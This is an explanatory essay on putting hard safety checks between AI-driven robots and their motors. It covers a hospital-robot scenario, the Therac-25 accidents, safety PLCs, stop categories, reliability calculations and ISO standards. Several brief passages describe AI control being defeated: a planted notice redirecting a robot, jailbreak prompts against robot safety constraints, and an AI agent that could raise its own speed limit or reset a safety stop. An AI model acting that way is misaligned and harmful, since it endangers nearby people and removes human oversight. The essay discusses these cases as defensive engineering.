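# Enforcing AI Safety Limits at the Actuator Instead of in the Model

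## What does it mean to enforce a limit at the actuator?

An actuator is the part of a machine, such as a motor, valve, brake or pump, that turns a command into a physical effect. Enforcing a limit at the actuator means putting a check directly in front of that part, so that the machine never carries out a command beyond the limit, whichever program issued it. Engineers have long built such checks. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes a safety fence at a Japanese plant in 1981 that disconnected a robot's power supply when someone unhooked the fence. It would have cut the power regardless of which program was moving the robot's arm.

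The gate is the component that checks commands. It sits between the controlling software and the actuator, and it passes, changes or blocks each command. The person's instruction, the AI model, the planner and the ordinary controller are upstream, meaning they shape a command before it reaches the gate.

The old idea has a new application because general-purpose AI models now drive robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a November 2026 test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It never failed to fit a part from a conveyor onto a cart, but all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model for turning images and instructions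 into movement the same month. In a pilot on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot picked and sorted car parts with 96% success, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). One model tracked the workflow and another moved the arms and hands. DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials. These success rates don't show what the robot does when it fails, and a gate is meant to keep those failures harmless.

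### From a spoken request to a moving arm

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by a language model, describes a hospital delivery robot that an operator asks to carry a medicine package from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. If the robot also had an arm to lift the package off the desk, and a nurse made the request in ordinary words, a lot would happen between the request and the first movement of a motor.

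The language model receives the sentence, along with camera images and any other input the developer supplies, and produces a task that specifies which object to move, from where, and to where. Developers can add a check here that screens the instruction or the model's answer for harmful content. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in AI-driven machines, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an instruction with no harmful language can still lead to a hazardous action, because a text filter does not test whether the movement suits the robot's joints and surroundings. For example, "Put it down there" would pass a text filter, but the robot could injure someone whose hand is resting there.

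A planner then turns the task into steps and paths: drive along the public corridor, line up with the desk, reach, grip, lift. In some robots the language model also does this planning. A check at this point can compare the route with a map of permitted areas, or simulate the reach and look for collisions before the robot moves.

The controller turns the path into targets for individual wheels and joints, often hundreds of times a second, and corrects them as sensor readings come in. A check at this stage can compare each target with limits on speed or position and replace any that exceeds a limit with the nearest permitted value.

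The last stage before the motor is the motor drive, the electronics that turn a target into electric current. A check in or beside the drive can cap the current, which also caps the force. It can also cut the power if the shaft's measured speed exceeds a maximum.

Feng and colleagues sort the same chain into four layers, and the interfaces between the layers are natural places to insert a check. If the model runs in a data center, its output reaches the robot over a network. Inside the robot, messages from the decision software pass through middleware such as ROS 2, a widely used message-passing system for robots, and then device drivers and low-level data lines carry commands to the hardware. The boundaries between layers are logical, and their physical locations vary from robot to robot.

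A check further down this chain has less information about the task, but it can catch faults introduced at more stages. The language model's output contains words like "medicine" and "station 101", while the motor drive works only with a current in amperes, so a check there could not distinguish a medicine package from a box of gloves of the same weight. However, a check on the language model covers only that model's output. A fault in the planner or an intruder in the driver software can corrupt a harmless plan after that check, but a check at the drive still stops the result if it breaks a limit.

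Speed is another reason to put some checks close to the motors. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay by an MIT researcher, notes that language model agents leave long gaps between commands because they reason slowly and internet connections add delay. An arm about to strike someone has to be stopped within a fraction of a second. Models also connect to robots at different points. In tests that predate the November results, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. A gate at the motor drive covers both arrangements because both end in the same kind of command, whereas a gate between planner and controller would miss a model that writes code addressing the joints directly.

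A gate's envelope is the set of states and commands it permits, bounded by limits on quantities such as speed, force and position. For the hospital robot, the envelope might let the arm move at up to a quarter of a meter per second whenever a person is within reach, and faster when the space is empty. A safety function is a defined protective action with a stated reliability. For example, the designer might specify that the arm must stop when someone comes within half a meter, and how rarely that stop may fail. The action ends in a safe state, which for most machines is standstill with the power removed. Factories commonly run these functions on a safety PLC, an industrial controller with redundant and self-checking hardware.

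### Safe, authorized, wanted

In the AuthGuard-R scenario, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice along the way stating that Station 101 is closed and all packages should go to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, out of date or planted. The language model treats it as a change of orders and plans a new route. The route involves no collision, excess speed or dangerous handling, so a conventional safety monitor may approve every action in it, even though nobody entitled to change the destination has done so.

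An action's physical safety is therefore separate from its authorization, which is permission from someone entitled to give it. *AuthGuard-R* handles authorization by having the operator sign a mission before the robot sets off, so the gate has a destination to compare with the plan.

A signature does not prove that an action matches the responsible person's intent. Suppose the nurse said "101" out of habit, but the patient who needs the medicine moved that morning to a room beside Station 103. The robot drives to 101, as the signed mission specifies, and touches nobody on the way. The delivery is safe and authorized, but the medicine is in the wrong place. In this case, following the printed notice would have sent the package to the right station.

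The answers to these questions can also differ in an emergency, when a nurse with full authority may want the arm to move faster than is safe for the people around it. A gate's success on one question is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on the other two, and most of the existing engineering concerns physical safety.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a gate is that the AI model upstream of it is unreliable. Models are probabilistic, so the same request can produce different outputs, and nobody can test every situation a model might meet. People can also mislead models, though developers have made real progress against this. On ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a DeepMind test with several hundred prompts that disguise an attack on a robot's safety constraints as a normal request, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5%, 凤凰网 reports, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. About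 one in 200 of these fixed prompts still succeeded, and an attacker outside a test can keep rewriting prompts that fail.

The next premise is that engineers can test a small fixed mechanism far more thoroughly than a model. A circuit that compares shaft speed with a maximum has two inputs and one output, and an engineer can list most of the ways it can fail, such as a broken wire, a stuck relay or a drifting sensor. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, observe more generally that hardware usually has far fewer ways to fail than software, which makes it easier to build protection against hardware failures. The premise seems sound, but testing establishes only that the mechanism meets its specification, so a speed limit that someone set too high will pass every test.

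The claim that harm needs an actuator is almost trivially true for injuries caused by movement, because a robot cannot crush a hand without moving, whatever goes wrong upstream. But other kinds of harm don't require movement. The mission in *AuthGuard-R* rules out video recording, and a camera can invade a patient's privacy with every motor switched off. A robot can also cause harm by not moving, for example by failing to deliver medicine.

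The weak premise, which people often leave unstated, is that the gate can measure the quantities that define the harm. It can measure force, speed and position. But a gate whose only inputs are motor currents and joint angles can't detect that a package contains the wrong medicine, even though it can keep the gripper from crushing the package. Designers can extend what the gate measures. For example, if the pharmacy prints a barcode on each package, a gate with a reader and a trustworthy list can detect one kind of wrong delivery. Each such addition makes the mechanism larger and the list more important, which reduces the advantage of being small and fixed.

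### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records, and their account is the standard argument for keeping protective hardware in computer-controlled machines.

The machine treated patients in two modes. For shallow tumors, it used a beam of electrons, which magnets spread to a safe concentration. For deeper tumors, it drove a beam with about 100 times the current into a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main danger was that the strong beam would fire with the turntable in the wrong position.

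Two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, were based on machines that worked without a computer. They kept those machines' hardware interlocks, which block the beam unless certain physical conditions hold. In the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these interlocks, including the one that checked the turntable, with software checks.

In March 1986, at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, a practiced operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the magnets, and because it cleared a flag too early, it missed edits made during most of that time. One routine positioned the turntable for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The screen showed that the beam was ready. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads. According to later simulations, he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than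 a second. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who also died.

The Therac-20 contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class began, sometimes three times a week. The students were triggering the bug by editing their entries in unusual ways, but independent protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The same error killed people on the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits. The two machines differed in other ways, but comparisons this close are rare in the history of accidents.

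Repairing individual bugs did not make the Therac-25 safe. In January 1987, a different software error at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, exposed a patient to perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had excluded programming errors and, without justification, put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. After Yakima, the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation. In February 1987, AECL announced changes including a hardware circuit to halt the beam after a single excessive pulse, and a separate turntable sensor that several groups had been requesting since an accident in 1985.

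Leveson and Turner advise keeping standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. The advice also applies to a robot controlled by a language model, though the Therac hazard suited a gate unusually well because it could be described as a forbidden combination of two physical quantities, beam current and turntable position. Even so, the ion chambers, the sensors that measured the dose, saturated in the intense beam and indicated a low dose. At Tyler, the console showed 6 units delivered out of 202, and the operator pressed the key to proceed. A gate that relied on those readings alone would have registered a massive overdose as an underdose.

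The lesson also calls for caution because Leveson and Turner regard the coding errors in this case as untypical. They attribute most accidents involving computers to software requirements that left out or mishandled some condition. A designer who overlooks a condition when specifying the software may well overlook it when specifying the gate. Hardware backups may also depend on software. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain in use.

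### Proposals for new hardware

Independent developers now propose placing dedicated devices between an AI model and a motor. *Amygdalic Decision Architecture for Embedded AI Systems* (Sudhakar, 2026) describes a circuit on an FPGA, a chip with configurable internal wiring. A vision model classifies the camera image and sends the class numbers to the chip. The chip looks up their combination in a fixed table and triggers one of a small set of actions that the manufacturer has wired in. If the combination is not in the table, the chip uses a default, such as doing nothing or calling a human. An error in the model or an attack on it cannot produce an action outside the set, because no signal path leads to one.

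That guarantee assumes that the chip, the data link and the motor driver all work correctly, and Sudhakar leaves the analysis of their faults to future work. Sudhakar also says that the circuit does not ensure the right choice within the set. One of the paper's examples is a medical device whose options include "administer A" and "administer B". If the vision model misclassifies a patient who needs B as needing A, the circuit will still carry out A. No prototype exists yet, so there are no measurements of the design's performance.

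The forum post *Making actuator-boundary safety claims reproducible (SSC + conformance proposal)* describes Sentinel, a prototype device that sits between controller and actuator and caps speed, acceleration, effort and position independently of the software above it. Its developer does not consider the hardware especially novel and puts more weight on a shared way of testing such devices, consisting of a machine-readable statement of limits and stopping behavior, a test suite that includes malformed messages, and records that let an outsider rerun the tests. This would help buyers, who currently have little beyond the maker's word. The developer asks for funding to build the first public version and reports no test results.

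Sentinel's developer also wonders whether needless stops would tempt people to bypass the device. Past accidents give some reason to expect this. One clinic's Therac-25 could produce around 40 dose-rate malfunctions in a day, and the operator at Tyler had seen so many harmless stops that she continued out of habit. At the Japanese plant where opening the fence cut the robot's power, a maintenance worker named Kenji Urada climbed over the fence instead, and the robot, still powered, crushed him.

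## How does a safety PLC stop a machine that an AI is driving?

The fence that Kenji Urada climbed cut the robot's power only when someone unhooked it. Many modern robot cells have sensors that react to the person instead. Suppose the hospital bolts an arm to the floor of its pharmacy storeroom, where it takes packages from the shelves and loads them onto the delivery robot. A language model selects the package and directs the arm. Staff reach the arm through one opening, which has a light curtain across it. A post on one side emits a row of infrared beams, and a post on the other side receives them.

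### From the light curtain to the motor

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, engineers at Siemens, 2026) divides a safety function into detection, evaluation and reaction. In the storeroom, detection starts when a pharmacist steps through the opening and blocks a beam. The receiver then switches off two output signals. A colleague could also press the emergency stop button, which opens two electrical contacts. Current flows in these circuits only while everything is in order, so a cut cable has the same effect as a person in the opening.

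The signals run to a fail-safe input module, which compares each pair and passes the result to the safety PLC. A short program in the PLC keeps an output on as long as the curtain is clear, the button is released and no earlier stop is waiting for a reset. Otherwise, it turns the output off.

That output holds closed two contactors, which are heavy-duty relays wired one after the other in the supply to the motors. When the output goes off, springs open both and the motors lose power. Many machines instead use safe torque off, a function inside the motor drive. It blocks the switching pulses that rotate the motor's magnetic field, so the motor can't produce torque even though the drive's electronics stay on. As Veryha notes in *Safe working with machines*, ABB builds this function into all its drives.

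The language model's commands take a different route from the safety PLC's, through the planner, the motion controller and the drive. Nothing on that route can close a contactor or restore the torque, so the arm won't move even if the model keeps sending targets at full speed. Control Design's *How to expand the fieldbus and enable functional safety of a robot* (2025) describes a commercial version of this split, in which the manufacturer NexCobot uses one controller for motion and another for safety.

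In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, the curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, the input module adds 4 to 10, and one cycle of the PLC's program takes 15 to 40. Most of the stopping time comes afterwards, while the moving parts slow down.

### Faults in the safety chain

A safety chain may go unused for months. If an ordinary PLC's output stuck on during that time, nobody would notice until the arm failed to stop. A safety PLC therefore has two processors. In ABB's, each processor runs the safety program in its own area of memory, and the PLC compares the results. If they differ, the PLC puts the machine in its safe state without determining which processor was right. This means a fault in either processor stops the machine even when nobody is in danger.

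The input module compares its signals in the same way. Both contacts of the emergency stop button should open within a fraction of a second of each other. If only one opens, the other has stuck or its wire has shorted, and the module reports a fault and triggers a stop.

Comparison misses faults in parts that haven't had to change state, so the hardware also tests itself. An output module can switch its output off for less than a millisecond, too briefly for a contactor to release, and check that the voltage drops. The processors test their memory in the background. According to Veryha, a safety PLC qualifies for SIL 3 only if it detects over 99% of potential failures.

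Contactors need a separate check because heat from switching can weld their contacts together. An auxiliary contact, mechanically linked to the main ones, shows whether the contactor has opened. A Siemens safety PLC monitors for welded contacts in a demonstration by the electronics distributor DigiKey. If one of two contactors welds shut, the other still cuts the power, and the PLC blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault.

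A watchdog timer protects against the program itself hanging. The program has to restart the timer every cycle. If the program stops running, the timer expires and the hardware switches the outputs off.

After a stop, the PLC latches, which means it keeps the output off even when the beams are clear again. Without the latch, the arm would start moving as soon as the pharmacist had passed through the curtain and was standing beside it. In the design by Ding and colleagues, someone has to clear the opening or release the button and then acknowledge the stop at a panel. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard on positioning safeguards (ISO 13855), also requires designers to check that nobody can reach the reset control from inside the guarded space.

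The AI should not be able to reset the safety PLC after a stop. An integrator might let the language model acknowledge stops to save staff the walk to the panel, but the model could then restart the arm next to a person. Even when a person does the reset, it should only permit movement, and a separate command should start it. The motion controller should also discard its old targets, or the arm may jump toward a position the model set before the stop.

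### Sending a stop over a network

Many machines now send safety signals over the same network as ordinary data, which in the storeroom would include the arm's motion commands. Engineers treat that network as a "black channel", meaning that they assume nothing about its cables, switches or radio links when they argue that the system is safe, so the devices at the two ends do all the checking.

PROFIsafe, the protocol in the Siemens cell, uses three main checks. Each message carries a sequence number, so the receiver can detect messages that are missing, repeated or out of order. Each message also carries a checksum, a number that the sender calculates from the content. The receiver repeats the calculation and will almost certainly get a different result if interference has altered a bit on the way. Finally, the receiver runs a watchdog timer and stops the machine if no valid message arrives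 in time, so cutting the network also stops the machine.

Ding and colleagues tested this by breaking the link in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point, with three trials of each. The robot stopped within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials. Because it was a walking robot, standing still also depended on its balancing software. Twelve trials are enough to show that the timeout works for these kinds of break, but too few to establish how rarely it would fail.

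A longer timeout causes fewer needless stops on a busy network but delays a stop that someone needs. The limit in the Siemens cell was 192 milliseconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 meters per second to cover 31 centimeters. The checksum guards against accidental corruption but not deliberate forgery, which requires other defenses.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. In category 0, the safety system removes the power immediately, and friction and mechanical brakes bring the arm to rest. In category 1, the drive uses motor power to brake the arm, and the power goes off once the arm has stopped. In category 2, the drive brakes the arm in the same way, but the power stays on.

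Category 0 relies on the fewest parts, since no software has to work for the arm to lose power. However, a fast arm may swing off its path while it slows, and a raised arm sinks unless something holds it up, so robot arms have spring-loaded brakes that clamp when the power fails. Category 1 is gentler and can be quicker, but it relies on the drive to do the braking, and the same drive normally carries out the AI's commands.

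The safety PLC deals with that dependence by setting a deadline for the drive to stop. In an ABB example from ManualsLib's *Safety application examples*, pressing the emergency stop or interrupting the light curtain starts a category 1 stop, and the PLC monitors whether the drive stops within a preset time. ABB's drives offer two versions of this function, called "safe stop 1". The simpler one removes the torque after a fixed delay, whether or not the motor has slowed. The other monitors the deceleration and can intervene earlier. With a fixed delay, a faulty drive could keep the arm moving until the delay ends, so a careful designer counts the full delay as stopping time.

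### Reliability as a number

Engineers state the reliability of a safety function as its PFHD, the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the function from acting when needed, so a fault that only stops the machine unnecessarily doesn't count. Performance levels (PL) and safety integrity levels (SIL) are bands on this scale. PL d and SIL 2 cover probabilities from one in ten million to one in a million per hour, and PL e and SIL 3 require probabilities ten times lower.

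Under ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related controls, four properties determine the performance level:

- The **category** describes the structure. It runs from B and 1, for a single channel without regular tests, through 2, for a single channel with tests, to 3 and 4, for designs that tolerate a fault. It has nothing to do with the stop category.
- The **mean time to dangerous failure** is the average time before one channel fails in a dangerous way.
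- **Diagnostic coverage** is the share of dangerous failures that the tests detect.
- **Common-cause resistance** is a score for precautions against one event disabling both channels, such as separate cable routes. A design needs at least 65 points.

The last property matters because a second channel adds little protection if it fails together with the first. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in a million hours. If the failures were independent and the tests found them quickly, both channels would almost never be down at once. But if a tenth of the failures came from voltage surges that destroyed both, the pair would fail about once in ten million hours, and a third identical channel would hardly help. Ding and colleagues use the same one-tenth share as a conservative assumption.

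Good tests can also make up for the lack of a second channel. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, by an engineer at chipmaker Analog Devices who sat on the standards committee, gives an example with a target of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. A single channel meets this target if its mean time to dangerous failure is 62 years and tests detect 90% of dangerous failures. With two channels, tests need to detect only 60% if each channel's mean time to dangerous failure is at least 43 years.

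Siemens has published a full calculation for an emergency stop with its own safety PLC, which Ding and colleagues reproduce. It uses both ISO 13849-1 and a parallel standard, IEC 62061. The figures are dangerous failures per billion hours:

| Part of the chain | Components | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 0.906 | 0.119 |
| Evaluation | Safety PLC with input and output modules | 5.00 | 5.00 |
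| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 | 7.30 |
| Total | | about 7.35 | about 12.4 |

The failure rates of the parts are added together because the function fails if any one part does. Under ISO 13849-1, the total of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or roughly 15,500 years. This figure is calculated from component failure data and is easiest to interpret across a fleet: among 15,500 such machines running day and night, one would be expected to lose its emergency stop each year. Someone would be hurt only if they needed the stop before anyone discovered the fault.

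Under IEC 62061, the total for the same hardware is one failure in about 9,200 years, mostly because the standard's rating for the contactors is five times worse. Both results meet PL e and SIL 3, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the exact number of years. The figure also depends on use, because contactors wear each time they switch. If a new AI model led staff to trip the curtain ten times as often, the contactors' mean time to dangerous failure would fall to a tenth.

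A larger omission from the calculation is errors in the specification. Suppose the hospital later cuts a serving hatch into the storeroom wall, and a nurse reaches through it toward the arm. Nothing crosses the light curtain and every component works correctly, so the PLC leaves the power on. The calculated figure is still 15,500 years, because it covers only random hardware failures. It would not reflect an error in the PLC's program either. Standards deal with design errors through reviews, tests and documented procedures, none of which yields a comparable probability.

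The Analog Devices engineer argues that in complex technology these systematic failures are a bigger concern than random ones. This was one of the engineer's objections to the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, which required PL d with two channels or an equivalent. Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) explains that under this rule no single fault could disable the safety function. It also describes designs in which the safety channels share chips with the robot's main computing and communication. The 2025 edition of the standard no longer requires a second channel, and the limit is 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 258 years.

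The required level now varies by function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists PL d as the default for a protective stop, the kind a light curtain triggers, and only PL c for the emergency stop. The emergency stop has a lower default because it is a backup that works only if a person sees the danger and reaches the button. Designers can depart from the defaults if they do a more extensive risk assessment.

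### How far away the curtain must be

A perfectly reliable stop is useless if it comes too late. The traditional formula from ISO 13855 for the distance between a light curtain and the danger is

S = K × T + C

K is a person's approach speed, and T is the time from when a beam is blocked until the dangerous movement stops. C allows for how far a hand can reach between the beams before it blocks one. If the curtain detects any object at least 30 millimeters thick, C is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimeters.

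Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives K, the approach speed, as 2,000 millimeters per second for a reaching hand and 1,600 for a walking person. For an arm that stops 0.3 seconds after someone breaks the light curtain's beam, the faster speed gives a distance of 2,000 × 0.3 + 128 = 728 millimeters. Because that exceeds 500, the designer may use the walking speed instead, which gives 1,600 × 0.3 + 128 = 608 millimeters. The curtain has to stand at least that far from the nearest point the arm can reach.

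T includes the response times of the safety devices as well as the arm's braking time, though they are easy to overlook. If the arm alone needs 0.3 seconds to stop, the slowest response times of the curtain, input module and PLC in the Siemens cell add 0.061 seconds, and the distance grows to 706 millimeters. Pilz advises either using the highest of ten measurements or adding the response time of the safety devices, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance.

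The November 2024 edition of ISO 13855 gives the formula as S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z. D_DS replaces C. According to Controls, Drives & Automation, designers now derive it from how far a person could reach over, through or under the curtain, so a low curtain can require more than 128 millimeters. Z adds an allowance for things like measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes. If D_DS is still 128 and Z is zero, the distance is again 608 millimeters. A Z of 50 would make it 658. ISO 10218-2, which covers complete robot installations, appeared three months later but still refers to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, so the older formula remains in use.

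Both versions assume that people walk. ISO states that the standard doesn't consider running, jumping or falling, and that it applies to people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 3 meters per second would cover 900 millimeters in the 0.3 seconds the arm needs to stop, more than the 608 millimeters that the formula allows.

For machines that move toward the person, the 2024 edition adds the distance the machine itself covers. Pilz's version of the calculation includes the machine's possible acceleration during the safety system's response time, so the designer assumes that the controller may still be speeding the machine up when the person appears. This assumption is sensible when an AI drives the machine, because nobody can predict the AI's next command.

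### Working next to the arm

A curtain that stops everything suits a storeroom that people rarely enter. If pharmacists work beside the arm all day, the hospital needs safety functions that let them share the space with it. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers several of these functions. The European Union recognized it as a harmonized standard in September 2026, so a robot that follows it is presumed to meet the legal safety requirements the standard covers.

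The simplest arrangement is a monitored standstill, in which the arm stops when a person comes close but keeps its power, as in a category 2 stop. The safety controller monitors the arm's position and cuts the power if a joint moves. Once the person has left, the arm can resume without a full restart. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists monitored standstill among the standard's new terms.

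Speed and separation monitoring lets the arm keep moving and slows it as a person approaches. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual formula for the arm's highest permitted speed toward the person, which in simplified notation is

v = √(h² + (a × t)² + 2a × (d − m)) − a × t − h

Here d is the current distance, m the smallest distance allowed, h the person's walking speed, t the delay before the arm brakes and a its deceleration. The formula adds the distances the person and the arm cover before the arm stops, and requires that at least m remains between them. With the study's values (h = 1.6 m/s, t = 0.15 s, a = 2.5 m/s² and m = 0.25 m), the arm may move at up to 1.41 m/s when the person is 2 meters away and 0.56 m/s at 1 meter, and it must stand still at 0.49 meters.

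This caution greatly reduces how much work the machine gets done. Parma and colleagues simulated a robot arm for 15,000 seconds with recorded human movements. Under the usual formula, the arm averaged 15% of its planned pace and completed 41 laps of its task. A controller that could swerve around the person completed 994 laps, but it strayed far from the planned path, where an arm might hit shelves or walls. Another version that limited the swerving cut the average path error by 63%.

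Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it mild enough to prevent injury. IBF Solutions explains that the standard distinguishes between a body part that the arm clamps and one that it only pushes aside. Designers have to respect limits on force, which matter most for broad contact with the arm itself, and on pressure, which matter most for sharp edges. A reduced-speed function also limits the robot to 250 millimeters per second.

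The delivery robot in the corridor is formally outside the scope of ISO 10218-2, which excludes healthcare, places open to the public and the movement of arms on mobile platforms (ISO, 2025). Its designers can use the same functions, but they can't rely on this standard to show that the robot is safe.

These functions respond only to blocked beams, distances, speeds, positions and forces, so they work the same way whether the model is fetching the right package, fetching the wrong one or following an intruder's instructions. The light curtain would still stop the arm if the hospital replaced the language model.

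The limits depend on what the arm might be asked to do. A heavier package can lengthen the stopping time used to set the curtain's distance. ISO 10218-1 partly addresses this with safety functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance. Contact pressure is harder to control because it depends on the object in the gripper. ISO counts the workpieces and the task program as part of the robot application, and only a whole application, not a robot alone, can qualify as safe for collaboration. An engineer may have measured the contact pressure with a cardboard medicine box. If a nurse then asks for scissors and the model has the arm carry them point first, the same force that was harmless with the box can cause a stab wound.

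## When do safety standards accept an AI behind an independent safety layer?

The light curtain in the pharmacy storeroom stops the arm the same way whichever model controls it. If a conventional safety layer like this keeps the arm harmless whatever the model commands, safety engineers can avoid the hard problem of proving that the model itself is safe.

The main document on this approach is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no mandatory requirements, as Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* explains.

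### Three uses of AI

TR 5469 distinguishes three ways AI can relate to a safety function. An AI can be part of the safety function, for example as a neural network that uses camera images to determine whether to stop the arm. A conventional safety function can protect people from a machine that an AI controls, as the light curtain does. Or engineers can use AI to design a safety function, for example to write the safety PLC's program.

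The report also gives a finer scale of usage levels, shown here with examples from the pharmacy:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A neural network stops the arm when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A model warns that a contactor is wearing out |
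| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that decides automatically | A model writes the program that stops the arm |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A model looks for gaps in the test plan |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A language model drives the arm |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it | A model counts stock on a separate computer |

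The language model fits level C even though it can't override the light curtain. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a model that drives an arm can do that.

A separate scale classifies the technology. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards, such as a model with a few parameters that they can inspect. Class II is AI that doesn't fully fit those standards, but for which engineers can identify extra methods to compensate. For class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. A large language model would probably fall into class III today.

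Of the three uses, a conventional layer around an AI-controlled machine is the easiest to certify because the evidence it needs is the easiest to produce. Suppose instead that a neural network decides when to stop the arm, and the hospital wants at most one dangerous failure in ten million hours. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, equivalent to running about 3,400 robots for a year. A new version of the network could require a new test. If an AI only helps to write the PLC's program, engineers can review and test the finished program, though they still have to find the AI's mistakes.

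Certifiers can assess a light curtain and a safety PLC using known failure rates and established design methods. The class of the model driving the arm barely affects their calculation, and the hospital can replace the model without repeating most of the certification work.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes an attempt to build protection around an AI controller using the architectural measures in TR 5469. The German research institute, working for Hitachi, trained a simulated arm by trial and error to move a workpiece while a person entered its space. It then added several run-time checks and ran 10,000 simulated scenarios. Each check made the arm safer, and combining them all worked better than using any one alone. The checks also intervened in some scenarios that the AI would have completed safely, which reduced productivity. The results support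 the approach, but the institute gives no figures for the safety gain or for the productivity loss, which it calls acceptable.

### What the safety layer needs

The argument for ignoring the model's quality first requires that the safety layer be independent of the AI. A fault in the AI, or in anything it shares with the safety layer, must not disable both. An arm that uses one camera to find packages and detect people fails this test, because a smear on the lens could make the model swing the arm the wrong way and also hide a person standing there. A shared power supply is less of a problem if losing power stops the arm. The model must also be unable to change the safety layer's settings. An AI agent with access to the PLC's engineering software could raise a speed limit without touching the hardware.

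The layer also needs a safe state that it can reach without the AI. For the storeroom arm, that means stopping with the brakes on. A two-legged robot that falls over when it loses power has no safe state this simple.

Finally, sensors have to detect the hazard early enough for the machine to reach a safe state. They can't detect some hazards, such as the wrong medicine in the right box.

This last condition is harder to meet with a general-purpose model than with a conventional program. ISO/IEC defines a safety function for a specific hazardous event, so engineers have to identify the event before they can design protection against it. If an arm repeats one programmed movement, they can list the hazards in a workshop, but if it accepts requests in ordinary words, the list depends on what people will ask for. A hospital can shorten the list by restricting the arm to sealed boxes below a certain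 weight, but that restriction also needs a reliable check.

### How much protection the layer can claim

Even a layer that meets these conditions sometimes fails. How often such a failure leads to a hazardous event depends on the demand rate, meaning how often the safety function has to act.

Take a safety function with 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour that its self-tests don't detect, and suppose technicians test it fully once a year, or every 8,760 hours. A failure can happen at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half a year. The probability that the function is out of order at a random moment is therefore

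10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻⁴

or about one in 2,300. With one demand per decade, the expected number of hazardous events is 0.1 × 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, or about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

Now suppose the AI drives the arm less carefully and the function has to act every day. The first demand after a failure leads to a hazardous event, and people then take the arm out of service and repair it. Each failure can therefore cause only one event, so there are at most 10⁻⁷ × 8,760, or about 8.8 × 10⁻⁴, events per year. That is about 20 times as many as before, although demands are 3,650 times as frequent. Multiplying 365 demands by the same probability as before would give 0.16 events per year, which is too high because it counts a single failure again on every day until the next test.

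That leveling off depends on someone noticing the fault. If a pharmacist walks through a dead light curtain unhurt and doesn't realize that the arm kept moving, the fault remains and the next person is unprotected too. The calculation also leaves out the extra contactor wear from frequent stops.

ISO/IEC classes the designers' failure to cover a situation as a systematic failure, which only a change to the design or to procedures can eliminate. Whenever a nurse reaches through the new serving hatch, the light curtain fails to respond, but it still passes its yearly test. If a fixed share of dangerous situations falls outside the rules, the number of hazardous events grows in proportion to the number of dangerous situations.

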